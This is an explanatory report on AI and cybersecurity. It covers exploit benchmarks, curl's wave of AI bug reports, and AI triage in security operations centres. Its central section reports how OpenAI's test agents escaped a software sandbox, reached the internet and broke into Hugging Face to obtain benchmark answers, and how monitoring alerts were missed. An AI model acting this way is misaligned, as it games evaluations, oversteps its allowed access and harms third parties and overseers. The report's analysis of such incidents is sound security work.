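| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% |

In some ways the test was easier than a real attack. Somebody had already found the flaw, the developers had switched off the safeguards that normally make models refuse such work, and the main results are for software with some of its standard defences disabled. Turning those defences on cut the success rates substantially but not to zero. Besides exploiting a flaw, a real intruder has to choose a target, move through its network and find something worth taking.

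The costs are more worrying than the percentages. GPT-5.5's attempts cost an average of $34.55 each, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. Including failed attempts, each working exploit cost roughly $260, a price at which a criminal could afford to fail six times out of seven.

A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. These scores also date from May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. In July, OpenAI (2026) pointed to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks. By then OpenAI had a more dramatic example of its own, which started when it tried to measure a new model on ExploitGym.

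### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of its servers over a weekend and carried out many thousands of actions. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know who had run the agents or which model they used. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. Willison (2026) quotes both statements in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

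OpenAI had been using ExploitGym tasks to measure the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with their usual safeguards switched off. The containment meant to keep the models off the internet failed. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the tasks and broke in to get them. OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company.

OpenAI gave the following dates in its technical report:

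| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research network; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal system and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
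| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own servers. OpenAI noticed the activity six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face had published an account of it. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was accurate about OpenAI's network, but a reader could easily have thought that OpenAI had detected its models' attack while it was happening.

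The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys for the company's live systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services, according to an update OpenAI added to its statement on 28 July. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

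OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, after CrowdStrike had checked the key findings. The same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. They found that 1,206 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). OpenAI's dates for the break-in itself cover only three days, so the longer period probably includes the agents' search for a way in.

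This is by far the best documented of the four cases. Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents before it knew whose they were, and OpenAI then found its own records of the same attack. OpenAI may have liked the implication that its models were extremely capable, but it also had to admit that its staff had missed several warnings. It paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

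The public record still depends heavily on what OpenAI chose to release. Even after the August reports, the headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, advertised a list of what the company "still hasn't disclosed". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had asked for details of the hack to be released so that others in the industry could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Delangue also had an interest in this, because Hugging Face hosts open models and had used one to analyse the attack after commercial models refused to help.

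The case falls on both sides of the distinction between AI safety and AI security. It was a safety failure for OpenAI because no person intended the attack, but Hugging Face's security team still had to respond as it would to any other intruder on its servers.

### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic became the target. The start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's researchers had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sensitive internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on the Washington Post's reporting.

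The agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations in which staff discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said these systems held some business contacts and basic account records, but that nobody had reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the models.

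The two companies agree that the intrusion happened. They disagree about what it means and whether Cathedral behaved properly:

- Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced organisations in the country. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.
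- Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic accused it of breaking some of the programme's rules and of failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said that it had followed good research practice and looked at as little data as possible.
- Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access that day.

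Headlines such as *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) emphasized the speed of the breach. But Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours either exclude those days or count only the time that the agents were running. The figure also comes without a comparison to a skilled human team, which might have needed anywhere from an afternoon to a month.

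Cathedral sells protection against the danger it demonstrated, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to downplay the intrusion. The most useful outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request. Stamos concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem, and said that every large company struggles to control the outside software connected to its systems but that Anthropic could have done better. This assessment supports Cathedral's claim about the weakness but doesn't establish how much of the work the AI agents did.

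### Did ordinary controls fail, or is the attacker new?

The simplest explanation of the 2026 cases is that people neglected ordinary security. OpenAI's staff saw a warning on 27 June and let the test continue. After a second warning, they found that agents had taken over an internal system, and testing resumed within two days. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep said of the decisions to lower the guardrails and keep the experiment running, "Humans did that" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). The agents later used passwords and keys that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet. Stamos pointed out that Cathedral's route through a supplier's software was also familiar to security teams.

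Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made the same argument about OpenAI's test environment in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Khlaaf, who used to audit the safety of nuclear plants, said that they often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI used software to separate its models from the outside world, and Khlaaf called this kind of separation "notoriously insecure". OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards of the models it was evaluating, and an employee told Booth that the company did not monitor such models by default, although it closely monitored agents doing its internal work.

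This explanation is persuasive, but it would fit almost any break-in, because investigators nearly always find an ignored warning or an exposed password. It is harder to determine whether a human attacker with the same opportunities would have done the same thing.

The AI agents probably did some things that human attackers would not have done. OpenAI says its models found new ways to attack real systems without seeing the source code. Hundreds of agents then shared what they learned, so a discovery by one was soon available to the rest. They also kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, where most people would have given up. Criminal gangs can be persistent and well organised too, but few have 700 members available at any time.

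The agents broke in to get a better score on a test, a motive Hugging Face had no reason to expect. Security teams usually decide what to protect by asking who would want to attack them and why, so Hugging Face could reasonably have worried about thieves who wanted its customers' private models. Fear of prison also helps keep many capable people from breaking into companies, but that deterrent didn't apply to the agents.

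Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers couldn't contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the world should prepare for the possibility that even best practices "aren't really good enough". Their worries may be justified, but the incident is weak evidence for them because OpenAI hadn't followed best practices. It involved a very capable model and mediocre containment, so it doesn't show how the same model would do against the kind of isolation that Khlaaf recommends.

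There is also evidence that defences still work. Hugging Face detected the agents and stopped them. If Anthropic's account is right, Cathedral's researchers made no progress against Anthropic's own software and had to look for an easier target.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went well beyond this evidence in September. Citing the Hugging Face attack, a break-in at one company over a weekend, he warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's NCSC, called this "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". Martin objected that the scenario assumes three decades of defences would all be missing or fail at once, from divided networks to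 the teams that find and dismantle networks of hijacked computers. Nobody had explained how one swarm could take and keep control of so many different systems.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. The attacker chooses targets in a new way and can make more attempts at once, but the defences that would have stopped it are mostly old. Security teams now have less time to correct mistakes. If hundreds of agents are searching, one of them will find an exposed password sooner, and staff need to respond the same night to an alert they could once have left until Monday.

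For now, most criminals can't do what OpenAI's models did. OpenAI never made the research model available to the public, had removed its safeguards, and supplied the computing power. GTG-1002 used a model that anyone could buy, but people had to approve the important steps and check for invented results. The gap between what criminals can do and what OpenAI's models did is likely to shrink as stronger models become available.

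### What a threat report should contain

The four cases compare as follows:

| | Ransomware paper | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a named victim confirm the attack? | Not applicable, as the attacks were real but the AI was in doubt | No | Yes | Yes |
| What shows that AI did the work? | Almost nothing | Anthropic's records, mostly unpublished | OpenAI's records and an independent investigation | Cathedral's account |
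| Who checked it? | Critics, after publication | Nobody named | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | One outside expert, who read a draft |
| What did the publisher gain or lose? | Safe Security sells AI-based tools | An advertisement and an embarrassment | Mostly an embarrassment | An advertisement |

A believable report should first define terms such as "AI-driven", which might mean that a model ran the attack or that someone used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. If the report gives a percentage, it should state how many attacks the researchers examined, how they chose them, and how they handled attacks where they couldn't tell whether AI was involved. Siegel and colleagues' 80% would not have met this requirement, because nobody had looked at the attacks one by one.

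The report should also separate what the AI did from what people did. Ideally, it would include a log of actions with the human decisions marked, but even selected excerpts would be much better than a bare estimate such as "80–90%". The log should include failures too. If a model invented half of its passwords, defenders need to know that as much as they need to know how many worked. An estimate of how an ordinary attacker would have done against the same target would help even more, but none of the four reports includes one based on measurement.

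Confirmation from the victim is valuable because the victim has evidence that the company publishing the report lacks. Victims often want to stay anonymous, but an outside investigator can check the facts with them privately and confirm them publicly. Publishing a complete working attack could help the next attacker, but if the company withholds everything, readers have only its word. It can instead share the full method privately with the makers of the vulnerable software and independent reviewers, and publish the traces that other security teams need to search for. If it leaves out the traces, it should explain why and say who received them.

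METR has called on AI companies to go further by keeping systematic logs of incidents in which agents misbehave, and by letting independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR does this sort of work itself, so it isn't neutral. But its investigation revealed how many agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody outside OpenAI could have known in July.

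First reports usually contain mistakes, and readers should be able to see what was later changed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that OpenAI's corrections weren't a failure of public reporting, because it dated them instead of changing the claims silently. MIT did worse by this standard when it replaced the ransomware paper with a note that left out what was wrong with the paper, so anyone who had quoted the 80% figure could have read the note and kept quoting it.

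Companies decide whether to publish most of this information. California and New York require large AI developers to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth reports that their laws apply only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face was far below those thresholds, so OpenAI could legally have kept it private. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the state legislature passed would have required disclosure, and blamed the change on lobbying by OpenAI and others.

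## AI-found software bugs and the people who must fix them

The skills that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face can also help developers find flaws before attackers do. The best record of how well this works is from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent much of 2025 complaining about AI-written bug reports. By late 2026, a company using AI had found more vulnerabilities in curl than any other group or person.

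Flaws in curl matter because it runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Stenberg estimates that perhaps thirty billion copies are installed.

### The flood of false reports

The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, or about $1,100 each. But only about 5% of the reports it had received in 2025 described real vulnerabilities. About 20% were "AI slop", in which a chatbot had described a problem that didn't exist.

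By these figures, about three-quarters of the reports were in neither group. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", though he suspected that AI had written some of it. AI therefore wasn't the programme's only problem, but it let people who didn't understand curl produce long, technical-looking reports, and somebody had to read each one before rejecting it.

Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report. Eight reports arrived in one week that July, which at those rates took the team a combined 12 to 96 hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single false report could use up all of that time.

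LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He made people declare whether they had used AI, and they answered honestly for three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 the project received seven reports within 16 hours (ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*), and Stenberg announced the end of the bounty, which closed on 1 February.

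### The first genuine finds

Good reports had started to arrive well before then. On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in curl. Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters. Stenberg wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that this seemed to be the first time anyone had used AI to accurately find a security problem in curl, though he couldn't tell how much of the work people had done.

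The following month, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with the AI tool ZeroPath. The developers fixed about 50 and dismissed the rest as false or too minor. Rogers sent two more lists, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent others, which brought the total to over 400.

This surprised the curl team because they already checked the code constantly. They used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and conventional analysers, which look for known patterns of mistakes. The AI tools could also compare the code with what it was supposed to do. For example, the telnet protocol treats a byte with the value 255 as the start of a command, so a program has to send that byte twice to send it as ordinary data. An AI tool found that curl didn't do this. In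 another case, according to a comment in the code, callers could leave out a certain value, but curl would have crashed if they had.

The tools could also read parts of the code that the team rarely tested, because conventional analysers need a working build and curl has versions for over 100 operating systems. They found more mistakes of familiar kinds, but no AI had reported a new kind of vulnerability to the project by May 2026, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl up 2026 summary*.

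By spring the slop had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, found that 15% to 16% of reports were now real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the AI flood. Another 43% or so described ordinary bugs, so more than half of the reports were useful. The number of reports also rose, from about two a week in July 2025 to more than one a day by May 2026, and real vulnerabilities went from perhaps one every ten weeks to more than one a week.

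The tracking site stack.watch (2026) lists nine curl vulnerabilities for 2025 and 69 for 2026 up to late October. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the project's own count for 2026 had reached 81 by November, as many as curl's bug bounty had paid for in its first six years. Aisle's engineers found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year.

### Why the same technology gave noise and then results

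Better models are only part of the explanation, because good and bad reports arrived in the same months. In one week of December 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, counted six reports. Two were clearly slop and one was a real problem, but AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then waiting for publication. Rogers and Fort were security researchers using tools built for the job, while many of the people who sent slop seem to have believed whatever a chatbot told them.

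In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams built systems that found and patched flaws in real software with no human help. The systems had to check their own findings. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could count how many the systems missed. The table combines figures from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

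| | Semi-final, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first said that the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63, so older articles give a lower success rate. The two rounds also used different challenges, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly. But the 18 real flaws are good evidence that the systems could do more than find planted ones. The winner, Team Atlanta, did best at proving that flaws were real and had the highest rate of accurate submissions.

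DARPA advertised an average cost of about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties that can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison is too generous, since the $152 excludes two years of development and $29.5 million in prizes. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to examine software that people depend on, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects (Cybersecurity Dive).

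A working proof is a small program or input that triggers the flaw. It used to take a skilled person a long time to write one, but Stenberg says it is now a matter of "a prompt or two". A proof rules out the worst kind of slop, because nobody can trigger a bug in a function that doesn't exist. It doesn't show that the bug matters, though. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it. The curl team's verdicts were:

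| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch suggested in the last finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. Anthropic could accurately report that 91% of the findings identified a real problem, even though 89% of the claimed vulnerabilities weren't vulnerabilities. The curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which somewhat lowered the share it confirmed. Still, the scanner was much better at finding mistakes than at determining whether an attacker could use them.

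It is hard to say how much of the improvement in spring 2026 came from better models, since curl had ended its bounty only weeks earlier and people had less reason to send rubbish. But when Stenberg asked other projects in an informal social media poll whether they had seen the same change, developers of Firefox, git, Python, the Linux kernel and many others said yes. The end of curl's bounty can't explain the change at other projects.

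### Was Mythos dangerous or well marketed?

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It judged the model too dangerous to release publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access and $100 million in usage credits so they could fix their software first. Stenberg called this "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

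Somebody with access to Mythos ran it on curl and sent Stenberg the results on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, the curl team agreed with one, which they rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

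This is good evidence about what was left to find in curl, but weaker evidence about how well Mythos finds bugs. Earlier tools had already found the easy ones, as Stenberg acknowledged, and few projects test their code as thoroughly as curl does. A fair comparison would run Mythos and an older tool on the same previously unscanned code. Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery* reports that Mozilla patched 271 Firefox flaws it had identified with Mythos's help, but that doesn't show how many another model would have found.

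DARPA's finalists weren't impressed by the announcement either. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third, said, "This is the world that we've been living in for a while now." Theori sells a competing tool, so it had a reason to say this, but it had also been finding flaws in Linux and major databases.

*Project Glasswing has uncovered 10,000 vulnerabilities*, daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's May update, says that independent reviewers confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 Mythos findings as valid. That is much higher than the one in five confirmed for curl. The curl team's strictness may explain part of the gap, and so may the choice of software, since a tool will find more serious problems in neglected code than in curl.

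The argument that Mythos was dangerous depends more on whether it could turn flaws into working attacks, which the curl scan didn't test. ExploitGym tested this and found that Mythos exploited about ten times as many flaws as Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. That supports Anthropic's decision to be careful, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos, so Mythos wasn't far ahead for long.

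Attackers don't seem to have benefited much at first. In August, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck discussed its figures for the first half of 2026 on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). There were far more CVEs, but the number of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited wasn't growing year over year. He and the host also asked where the Glasswing findings were, since they should have been appearing in public by then.

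On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 open-source projects. Of those vulnerabilities, 97 had a patch and 88 had a public advisory (Openwall (2026)). Most of the rest presumably still needed someone to fix them.

The flat number of exploited flaws doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger for marketing, because we would also expect a flat number if keeping the model away from criminals had worked. The number is also a poor measure of how quickly attackers exploit flaws. If they exploited as many flaws as last year but reached each one in a day instead of a month, the annual count would barely change, but a company that patches monthly would be much worse off.

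### One bug from report to patch

On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. It affects uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. curl keeps a record in memory for each transfer. A malicious server could interrupt an upload in a way that made curl discard the record but keep a pointer to its old location. The server could then send data that landed there, and curl would treat it as its own record and run code of the attacker's choice.

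The attack is difficult because the victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server, and the attacker needs to know a lot about the victim's computer. Stenberg expected that most attempts would only crash the program. The curl team rated the flaw high severity, their second-highest level, which they had used only twice since 2021.

Tong's report came with a complete working demonstration, and the team confirmed the problem within hours. They shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six, and on 14 October they released curl 8.23.0, which fixed it and 21 other vulnerabilities (Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). The fix took 29 days to reach the public, partly because the team feared that rushing would introduce new mistakes.

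The next stage, getting the fix to users, can take longer. Most Linux users get curl from a distribution such as Fedora, which packages thousands of programs and often adds a fix to an older version. curl released a fix for a different flaw on 24 June. Fedora's security tracker has a ticket for that flaw, opened on 30 July and closed as fixed on 31 August, 68 days after curl's release (Javorsky (2026), in *CVE-2026-8927 curl*). Users still had to install the update.

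Some copies of vulnerable software may never get a fix. Staff at a large US power company found a file called `libcurl.dll` on a Windows computer, which their vulnerability scanner had flagged as out of date. They asked the curl project to upgrade it. Stenberg had to refuse, because thousands of Windows applications include their own copy of curl and only an application's maker can safely replace its copy. He advised the staff to find out which application used the file. The scanner could detect the problem in seconds and the fix was free, but the company had no quick way to apply it.

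Anthropic similarly says that finding vulnerabilities used to limit progress in software security, and that the limit is now how quickly people can check, disclose and patch them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells AI that finds vulnerabilities, but the dates from curl support the claim.

### What happens when reports arrive too fast

Suppose that a team of volunteers can deal with five reports a week. If reports arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average number of weeks between a report's arrival and the team's decision:

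1 / (5 − reports per week)

| Reports per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days |
| 4 | 1 week |
| 4.5 | 2 weeks |
| 4.9 | 10 weeks |

The team can cope with four reports a week but is in trouble at 4.9, an increase of less than a quarter. It can handle at most five a week, and above that the queue keeps growing. At eight a week, the queue grows by three every week. After ten weeks, 30 reports are waiting, one of which might be serious, and the newest will wait another six weeks.

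Requiring a working proof with every report can help a lot. If four of the eight weekly reports have no proof, and the team can reject each of these in a tenth of the usual time, the week's work falls to the equivalent of 4.4 ordinary reports and the queue starts to shrink. But the rule only helps while many reports fail it, so if AI tools write a proof for every report, the team is back to eight ordinary reports a week.

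This is roughly what happened to curl. Maintainers only have to answer a false report, but for a real one they must write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared, publish a detailed advisory and talk with the person who reported it. Better reports therefore brought more work. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. longform.social quotes Anthropic's report that some other maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

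The curl team took July off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and no emergency came up. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. But a private queue that nobody has time to read also leaves users exposed, and most of these flaws are unlikely to hurt anyone.

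### The strain on the CVE catalogue

Geller (2026) reported in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer’s big cybersecurity conference* that the CVE programme was among the worries at Black Hat, a large security conference held in Las Vegas in August 2026. The programme's rules can add to maintainers' workload. The curl project, for example, assigns its own CVE numbers, and the rules require it to respond to some critical reports within 72 hours. When Stenberg told the programme about the July holiday, it reminded him of this deadline. He replied that a higher body could assign numbers in an emergency.

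The curl team also considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but a researcher who is refused a CVE number can appeal, and someone else may then assign one. Stenberg has therefore set a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many new reports describe strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, and each report that gets a number creates work for every company whose scanner flags it.

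Severity scores make this worse. A flaw that Rogers reported in May could occur only if an application set up a particular HTTP/2 feature, reset the connection's settings and then closed it. curl rated the flaw low (OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536*) and fixed it by removing the feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government-backed database, gives the same flaw a critical score of 9.8 out of 10. A company that sorts its patches by score would treat it as an emergency and might patch it before a flaw attackers were already using.

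The curl team doesn't supply numerical severity scores because it doesn't believe in them, so other organisations assign them. The average score they gave curl's vulnerabilities rose from 5.8 in 2025 to 7.6 in 2026, even though the curl team rated nearly all of the 2026 flaws low or medium.

### What security teams need to change

Companies now run AI scanners on the open-source software they use, and can easily add to the flood of reports that maintainers receive. Before sending a report, someone should reproduce the flaw on the current version and name a realistic program in which an attacker would gain something by exploiting it. Naming such a program matters more now that AI tools can reproduce flaws. Stenberg also asks for an opening paragraph written by a person, since AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines. A suggested patch is welcome, but somebody who understands the code should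 check it, because most of the patches OSS Scanner sent still needed human work.

Companies have to apply more patches and apply them faster. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing. Attackers can also learn from a fix where the flaw was. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes a batch of fixes, an "army" of researchers uses AI to look for similar mistakes nearby, and criminals can do the same. The six weeks or so that companies typically take to patch a critical flaw therefore give attackers more opportunity than before.

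To shorten that time, a team needs a list of the applications that contain their own copies of common components, and contracts that set deadlines for suppliers to update them. It should rank patches by whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the company uses the affected feature, with the severity score as a rough guide. It could install routine updates automatically and keep its testers for systems where a bad patch would be expensive. Hospitals and power companies often can't patch quickly and will need to isolate some machines instead.

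DARPA's finalists offer operators of critical infrastructure tools that test patches automatically, but Nighswander said Theori, one of the finalists, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Of those that didn't sign, some couldn't get permission and others thought their own staff were sufficient.

Funding maintainers is probably the cheapest improvement. Anthropic committed $4 million to a project that helps them. That is useful but small compared with its $100 million in credits for Mythos, although organisations can use the credits to fix bugs as well as find them. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues for giving maintainers their own AI tools. The curl team already uses such tools to review new code, and Stenberg says they prevent some bugs, but he still wants companies to pay for more developers.

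So far few have offered to help. During the July holiday the curl project kept supporting its paying customers, which gave any company worried about curl a good reason to buy a support contract, but none did. A security team that can't get a contract approved can still lend an engineer for a few hours a week, because curl now handles most of its vulnerability reports in public and anyone can help check them.

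## AI in the security operations centre

Until a company installs a patch, somebody has to notice if an attacker uses the flaw. In large organisations, this is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and investigates alerts. Most alerts are harmless, and many SOCs receive more than they can examine, so vendors now sell AI that examines some of them. There is fairly good evidence that it saves analysts time, but much weaker evidence that it can safely close alerts by itself.

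### One alert from detection to closure

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert at a large university's SOC. A Windows computer on the network had contacted a public website that shows visitors their IP address. The site is harmless, but some password-stealing malware uses such sites to report where a victim is, so a detection rule raised the alert.

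An analyst then has to find out what happened. In this SOC, that usually means a series of lookups, most of which depend on an earlier answer:

1. Reputation services show whether the outside address is known to be malicious.
2. The SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the network, shows which internal address contacted it.
3. A record of temporary network addresses shows which computer was using that internal address at the time.
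4. The device register shows who owns the computer.

The analyst may also search the logs for suspicious programs on the computer. If nothing looks worrying, the analyst writes a short report and closes the ticket. Otherwise a more experienced colleague takes over and might disconnect the computer or reset the owner's password. In this case, the analyst closed the alert as harmless.

Hubbard, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides a SOC's work into collecting data, detecting threats, triage, investigation and response, and says AI is changing all of them. After detection, AI can do five main jobs, and its mistakes generally become more serious further down the table:

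| Job | What the AI does | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich | Looks up addresses, computers and owners | An analyst wastes time or starts from a wrong fact |
| Rank | Moves likely attacks up the queue | A real attack waits longer |
| Investigate | Chooses which logs to search and drafts a verdict | An analyst believes a wrong verdict |
| Close | Dismisses an alert without a person | An attack continues and nobody is looking |
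| Act | Disconnects a computer or disables an account | Staff can't work, or an important service stops |

The university's AI tool got this alert wrong. The alert linked to a sample of password-stealing malware as background information. The tool reported that the sample was on the computer, even though its own search of the computer's logs had found no sign of it.

### Microsoft's trials

The most careful trials come from Microsoft, which was testing its own products. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave each of 167 outside security analysts a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the top. A third got the emails in the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it.

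Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute in the headline result, which assumes that 12% of emails are malicious, that the agent makes no mistakes, and that it closes every email it considers harmless. If 20% are malicious and the agent is right less often, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from people not having to read the emails that the agent would have closed, so the time saved depends mostly on whether a SOC lets the agent close emails.

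The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced errors by swapping its verdicts and explanations. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the group without AI. Wrongly calling a harmless email malicious had no clear effect.

Bono concludes that there is little point in having people check the agent's "harmless" verdicts, since they mostly agree with it, and that the agent should close those emails itself, as Microsoft's product already does. But in the same data, analysts who had not seen the verdict caught 83% of these emails, so a SOC could instead have people check a sample with the verdict hidden.

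The trial is also less reassuring about missed attacks than Bono suggests. Analysts caught 70% of malicious emails when an imperfect agent closed emails it classified as harmless, against 79% without AI. After adjustment for experience, the drop was four percentage points and not statistically significant, but a trial this small can't rule out a considerably larger one. Analysts without AI, though, still missed about a fifth of the malicious emails, so an AI tool doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement.

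In a second study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used data from real SOCs to compare 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff, with 88 similar organisations that had not. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster relative to the others. The first two months showed no significant difference, perhaps because staff were still learning to use the tool. The third-month result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and the main analysis left out incidents that took more than 12 hours. Bono and colleagues also point out that an organisation might have bought Copilot because its SOC had just received a bigger budget, which could by itself have sped up incident resolution.

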